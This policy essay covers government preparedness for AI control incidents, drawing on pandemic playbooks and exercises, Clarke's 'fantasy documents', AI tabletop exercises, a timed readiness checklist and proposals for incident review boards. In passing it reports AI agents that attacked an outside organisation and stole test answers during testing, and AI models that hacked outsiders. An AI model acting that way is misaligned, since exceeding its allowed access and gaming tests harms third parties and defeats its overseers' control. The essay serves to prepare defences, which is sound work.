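Congress could close more of the gap by borrowing again from oil-spill law. When a spill seriously threatens public health or welfare, a federal coordinator must direct the clean-up, including the work of private companies. During the Deepwater Horizon disaster, BP's contractors operated the underwater robots and its employees knew the well, but federal officials could tell the company what to do. A similar law for AI would let CISA direct a developer's containment work without owning the technology or shutting down the whole company. CISA would also need officials who understood the technology well enough to give sensible directions. The Coast Guard had decades of experience with oil spills by 2010, whereas CISA and CAISI would be learning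 as they went.

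## Testing whether the playbook would be used

Governments have often written good plans and then not used them. After the Ebola epidemic of 2014–16, National Security Council (NSC) staff wrote a 69-page playbook for dangerous outbreaks. For each stage, they listed the questions to ask, the decisions to make and the agencies responsible. One question was whether health workers had enough protective equipment, with further steps for either answer. They included novel coronaviruses among the threats. President Trump's officials heard about the playbook in 2017 but never adopted it as policy. In May 2018 the White House dissolved the NSC office responsible for pandemics and divided its work among other offices.

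Politico revealed the playbook in March 2020 and estimated that officials following it would have started buying protective equipment about two months earlier than they did. An NSC official answered that the document was dated and that newer policies had replaced it. This was partly true, since the government had published a biodefence strategy in 2018. The playbook's list of questions could not have produced masks or working tests, but it might have led somebody to ask about them in January.

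### Pandemic exercises in the United States and Britain

American officials had also rehearsed a pandemic. From January to August 2019, the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) ran an exercise called Crimson Contagion with 19 federal agencies and 12 states. In the scenario, tourists returning from China brought home a new influenza virus that made 110 million Americans ill and killed 586,000. Participants were unsure which federal agency was in charge, and states did not know how to request supplies. HHS also concluded that the country could not make enough masks, needles and syringes.

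All of these problems recurred in 2020. In mid-March the White House moved coordination of the response from HHS to the disaster agency, FEMA, while governors bid against one another for equipment. HHS had finished its final report on the exercise only in January 2020, the month of the first confirmed American case of COVID-19.

Britain had more time to act on the lessons of its exercise, Exercise Cygnus, which took place from 18 to 20 October 2016. About 950 participants responded to a simulated influenza pandemic that could kill up to 400,000 people. Officials concluded that the country's plans and capabilities were "not sufficient to cope with the extreme demands of a severe pandemic". They had completed only eight of their 22 recommendations when COVID-19 arrived, partly because the government had moved staff to prepare for leaving the European Union without a deal. The exercise began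 in the seventh week of the simulated outbreak, so participants never had to decide whether to try to stop it.

In February 2016, British officials even rehearsed for a coronavirus in Exercise Alice, which simulated an outbreak of MERS. Participants asked for further work on quarantine and on South Korea's experience with the disease. The public did not learn of the exercise until 2021.

The UK COVID-19 Inquiry's first report, published in July 2024, concluded that Britain had prepared for the wrong pandemic. The government's only pandemic strategy, from 2011, dealt with influenza and concentrated on coping with a virus that had already spread rather than stopping it from spreading. Baroness Hallett, the inquiry's chair, wrote that the strategy was "virtually abandoned on its first encounter with the pandemic". She recommended a national exercise at least every three years, with findings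 published within three months and an action plan within six.

An AI playbook could rest on a similar hidden assumption, for example that the developer can always switch its model off. An exercise would expose this assumption only if its designers were willing to write a scenario in which it is false.

### Fantasy documents

In *Mission Improbable* (1999), the sociologist Lee Clarke offers a less charitable explanation for unused plans. He argues that organisations plan fairly well for events they have experienced. When regulators or the public demand a plan for something unprecedented, planners borrow from a familiar event that seems similar, and the result can look just as detailed as a plan based on experience. Clarke calls such plans "fantasy documents". Their main effect is to persuade people that experts have the danger under control, so the organisation has little reason to test them.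 Many of the planners believe what they have written.

One of Clarke's cases is the Exxon Valdez oil spill of 1989. Under the oil industry's plan, a barge with clean-up equipment should have reached the tanker within five hours. The barge took about 14 hours to arrive because it was under repair and its equipment was not on board.

Another example is the Shoreham nuclear power station on Long Island. Suffolk County refused to take part in evacuation planning because it did not believe anyone could evacuate the area safely. The power company wrote a plan anyway. When the federal government held an exercise in 1986, stand-ins played the missing state and county officials.

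People usually defend planning by quoting President Eisenhower's remark that plans are worthless but planning is everything. People who plan together learn whom to call and what other agencies can do, and they still have that knowledge if the plan turns out to be wrong. New York City's emergency management office lost its headquarters when 7 World Trade Center collapsed on 11 September 2001. Within days, staff had built a new one on a Hudson River pier where they had planned to hold a bioterrorism exercise on 12 September. James Kendra and Tricia Wachtendorf, who studied the response, credited it largely to the staff's existing relationships and ability to improvise.

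On 17 December 2019, South Korea's disease-control agency ran a tabletop exercise in which staff talked through how they would respond to a family returning from China with an unknown pneumonia. They worked out how to identify the pathogen and test for it, and they used that method a month later. But South Korea had also reformed its laws and agencies after a deadly MERS outbreak in 2015, so the exercise deserves only part of the credit. A 2017 review of research on health emergency exercises, by Elena Skryabina and colleagues, found that they improve participants' knowledge and confidence, but found much less evidence that they improve the response to a real emergency.

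Clarke's argument is stronger when consultants write the plan or its main readers are regulators. The reply works when the people who planned are still in their jobs and are the ones who respond. *Dems seek top-to-bottom assessment of CISA workforce* (Starks, 2026) reports that about 1,000 workers have left CISA, and many of the contacts they made will have gone with them. Another simple test for a fantasy document is whether anybody has ever done each step. The model playbook in the previous section would fail this test today because nobody has rehearsed its steps.

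### AI exercises since 2024

The first US government exercise with companies on AI security incidents took place on 13 June 2024 at a Microsoft office in Reston, Virginia. It lasted four hours and involved more than 50 AI experts, according to CISA. CyberScoop (2024) listed the FBI, the NSA and the Defense Department among the agencies, and OpenAI, IBM and Palantir among the companies. Cybersecurity agencies from Britain, Australia, Canada and New Zealand observed.

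In the first exercise of CISA's *Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative (JCDC) Artificial Intelligence Cyber Tabletop Exercise Series*, participants simulated a cybersecurity incident involving a system that used AI. The stated objectives mostly concern how agencies and companies share information and improve their response plans, and do not include stopping a system that is acting on its own. Scale AI hosted a second exercise later that year, where AI companies and infrastructure operators tried out a draft of CISA's AI playbook.

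CISA published the playbook in January 2025, saying that the two exercises had helped refine it and promising regular updates. The playbook covers information-sharing, the problem that CISA had chosen to rehearse.

Later exercises have mostly simulated a human adversary. In July 2026, American lawmakers war-gamed a Taiwan crisis that included simulated Chinese cyberattacks on US infrastructure (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Lawmakers get taste of AI-enabled cyberattacks in China-Taiwan war game*). The EU's Cyber Europe exercise in June 2024 simulated a foreign power's attacks on energy companies. In 2025, Asia-Pacific emergency response teams held a drill on ransomware and generative AI. In November 2026, NATO's cyber centre in Estonia gave participants AI agents as tools for offensive operations (Kovacs, 2026, *NATO's Crossed Swords Exercise Brings AI Agents Into Cyber Operations Training*). Britain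 red-teamed its general assessment of national response capabilities for the first time in 2026, according to Mengesha and colleagues.

In one RAND game, current and former officials played senior members of the National Security Council responding to a cyberattack that turned out to involve uncontrolled AI agents. Their choices depended heavily on whom or what they thought was responsible. Such games can show how officials reason, but not whether a duty officer would answer a call during a real incident.

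Raw Story's *AI brass war-gaming political revolt after a 'catastrophic' event insiders call inevitable* (2026) relays an Axios report that senior leaders at Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies are practising for the public and political backlash after a disaster, most likely a major cyberattack. Those executives could also find an afternoon to rehearse how to stop the agents.

### How many countries have plans or exercises

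The World Internet Conference compared 24 countries using public evidence up to the end of August 2026 and found that around 40 per cent had "relatively stable arrangements" for responding to AI incidents. To qualify, a country needed an emergency plan covering AI and some evidence of coordination, recovery or later improvement. It also needed a record of either an exercise or a real response, so it could qualify without ever holding an exercise.

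Seven of the 24 countries had relatively stable arrangements for sharing risk information and running exercises with other countries. To qualify, a country had to have joined a multinational exercise with an AI scenario since January 2024, and to have either an information-sharing arrangement on AI or a joint warning with a foreign body. The scenario did not have to involve an AI system acting without instructions, so a drill about criminals using a chatbot could count.

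These figures probably miss some secret plans, and the researchers caution that finding no evidence of a plan does not prove that none exists. The figures may also overrate countries that publish a lot. In October 2019 the Global Health Security Index, which also relied on public information, ranked the United States first and Britain second among 195 countries for pandemic preparedness.

### Designing an exercise that can fail

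An exercise is of little use if its organisers will not let it go badly. In 2002, the American armed forces held a huge war game called Millennium Challenge. Paul Van Riper, a retired Marine general playing the enemy, sent orders by motorcycle courier to avoid electronic surveillance and sank 16 American ships in a surprise attack. The organisers refloated the ships and restricted what he could do. They had reason to continue, because thousands of troops were waiting to practise later stages, but the final result was weak evidence of whether the fleet could have survived.

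An AI exercise could start with the model playbook's scenario of an unreleased model on rented computers. Five conditions would make it harder:

1. **No notice.** Tell participants the month but not the day, and begin at 2 a.m. on a Sunday with one confusing report. They fail if the report sits in an inbox until Monday.
2. **An ambiguous cause.** The organisers write down the true cause and seal it. They then supply evidence consistent with a state, criminals and an AI system that nobody instructed. Players fail if they accuse a country too early, or if they postpone containment until they know the culprit. The cause must change between exercises, or everyone will learn to blame the AI.
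3. **Missing officials.** Draw lots to remove the leader and one deputy. This is realistic, because CISA has lacked a permanent head since January 2025, as Rosenzweig (2026), in *Quo iisti CSRB?*, pointed out. Players fail if they wait for someone who is not coming.
4. **Unavailable AI tools.** Announce that the suspect model also powers the software with which responders sort alerts and summarise evidence. They fail if nobody can do the work another way.
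5. **A developer that disputes the facts.** Ask an experienced company lawyer to play the general counsel, who insists that the test was authorised, that every agent is contained and that the logs are confidential. Players fail if they accept this without checking, or if they have no next step after a refusal.

FedScoop's *Can government and industry prove they're ready for a cyberattack?* (2026) recommends that partners agree in advance what success means, because one team may count an alert as a success while another expects containment. Observers should time each decision, note whether the evidence was usable and record any disruption to essential services. The commentary also recommends repeating a test after each fix, because closing a ticket shows only that somebody acted.

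Safety limits how realistic an exercise can be. A few people outside the exercise need the power to stop it if a real emergency begins. Every message should carry the word "exercise", and test data should stay off live warning systems, since a simulated attack set off a real alarm at NORAD in 1979. Organisers can't cut a working hospital off from its software as a test, but they can ask one ward to work on paper for an hour.

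### A readiness checklist

CyberScoop's commentary *Train as you fight* (2026) argues that agencies need realistic exercises as well as checklists. A checklist is useful if each entry is a test with a time limit. The targets below are proposals, and a government might reasonably choose others.

| Test | Measure | Target | Sign of failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phone a developer's duty officer at a random hour | Minutes to reach someone who can stop a model | 15 | The person who answers needs permission |
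| Ask each agency separately who is leading | Minutes until all give the same name | 30 | Two names, or "we are coordinating" |
| Send developers sample addresses and passwords | Hours until they report a log search | 2 | A "no" that doesn't specify which logs they searched |
| Ask a cloud company to isolate a test machine | Minutes until it is offline but still running | 30 | Staff switch it off or wipe it |
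| Prepare a practice warrant application at a weekend | Hours until it is ready for a judge | 6 | Lawyers are still debating which law applies |
| Remove the official who takes a reserved decision | Minutes until a deputy decides | 30 | Staff keep ringing the absent official |
| Give technical evidence to engineers without security clearances | Hours until they can read it | 2 | The useful details are still classified |
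| Message a foreign contact point | Minutes until a person replies | 60 | An automatic reply, or nothing |
| Switch off the responders' AI tools | Hours they can keep working | 12 | Unread alerts pile up during the first shift |
| Retest problems from the last exercise | Share fixed within six months | 90 per cent | "Fixed" means that somebody wrote a memo |

One successful phone call is weak evidence that staff can reliably reach the right person. Even if they make 20 calls at random times and reach that person every time, the true failure rate could still be as high as 14 per cent, because a contact who answers 86 per cent of calls has about a 5 per cent chance of answering 20 in a row (0.86²⁰). At one call a month, 20 calls would take more than a year and a half, so it makes sense to call more often at first.

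A developer could also game the targets by answering calls quickly but still taking a day to stop anything. Officials should time the whole sequence at least once a year, from the first report to the isolation of the machine. The FBI's new cyber strategy, according to FedScoop, aims to cut the time between detecting a threat and notifying partners from days to hours, and from hours to minutes. Faster notification would help little if the recipient then spent hours looking for someone with authority to act.

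### Who reviews the incident afterwards

A real incident tests a playbook more severely than any exercise, but someone has to examine what happened. President Biden created the US Cyber Safety Review Board for this purpose by executive order in 2021, and it was in place from 2022, with members from government and industry. He told it to start with the SolarWinds breach, but it never reviewed it. The board completed three reviews, which covered a flaw in the widely used Log4j software, the hacking group Lapsus$, and a Chinese intrusion into American officials' Microsoft email accounts.

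The Microsoft review, published in April 2024, showed what such a board could do. It blamed a "cascade" of avoidable errors by the company (Hanson, 2026, *Major Outages Mount as Trump-Emptied Cyber Board Sits Vacant*). It also found that Microsoft had relied on a customer to notice the theft of its most important cryptographic keys (quoted in Rosenzweig). Two years later, OpenAI also failed to detect its agents' attack before the victim did.

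The Trump administration dismissed the board's members in January 2025, while they were investigating Salt Typhoon, a Chinese operation against American telephone companies. The Department of Homeland Security said it was cutting costs. The board has had no members since, and nobody finished its Salt Typhoon review. Andrew Garbarino, the Republican chairman of the House Homeland Security Committee, said the board had no mechanism to prevent conflicts of interest. It also had no power to demand documents and could investigate an incident only if the president, the homeland security secretary or CISA's director assigned it.

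Even a fully staffed board might not have reviewed the July attack. Its charter covered "significant" cyber incidents under PPD-41, and the theft of test answers would probably not have qualified. The charter would not have covered a control incident with no cyber element at all. OpenAI instead chose its own reviewers and the week they could examine.

Members of Congress have proposed two replacements. Morgan Luttrell, a Republican, and Ritchie Torres, a Democrat, introduced the ROOT CAUSE Act on 17 November 2026. It would set up a National Cyber and AI Investigations Board inside CISA. *Bipartisan bill would create cyber and AI review board* (DiMolfetta, 2026) adds that lawmakers are proposing safeguards for federal AI agents. Senator Ed Markey's September bill would create an independent board that could subpoena evidence. Both bills were in committee in November and will lapse unless Congress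 passes them by 3 January.

Markey's version is better suited to AI control incidents. CISA would probably help lead the response, so a board inside CISA would be judging its own parent agency. A company that disputes the facts is also unlikely to volunteer the records that would settle the dispute. But subpoenas make lawyers more cautious. Aviation law partly solves this problem by barring people who sue for damages after a crash from using the National Transportation Safety Board's reports as evidence. Congress could give AI investigators' reports the same protection.

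Congress can also investigate by itself. House Democrats have signalled plans to examine AI companies whose models hacked outsiders during tests, according to CyberScoop's *House Dems foreshadow an aggressive tone on AI, regulation* (2026). Hearings could reveal records that companies would prefer to keep private, but politicians looking for someone to blame may pay less attention to an outdated contact list. A standing board could start work automatically whenever an AI control incident affected an outside organisation, however small the damage, and publish its first findings within three months. Officials could then use the real sequence of events, with the cause removed, as the script for their next exercise.
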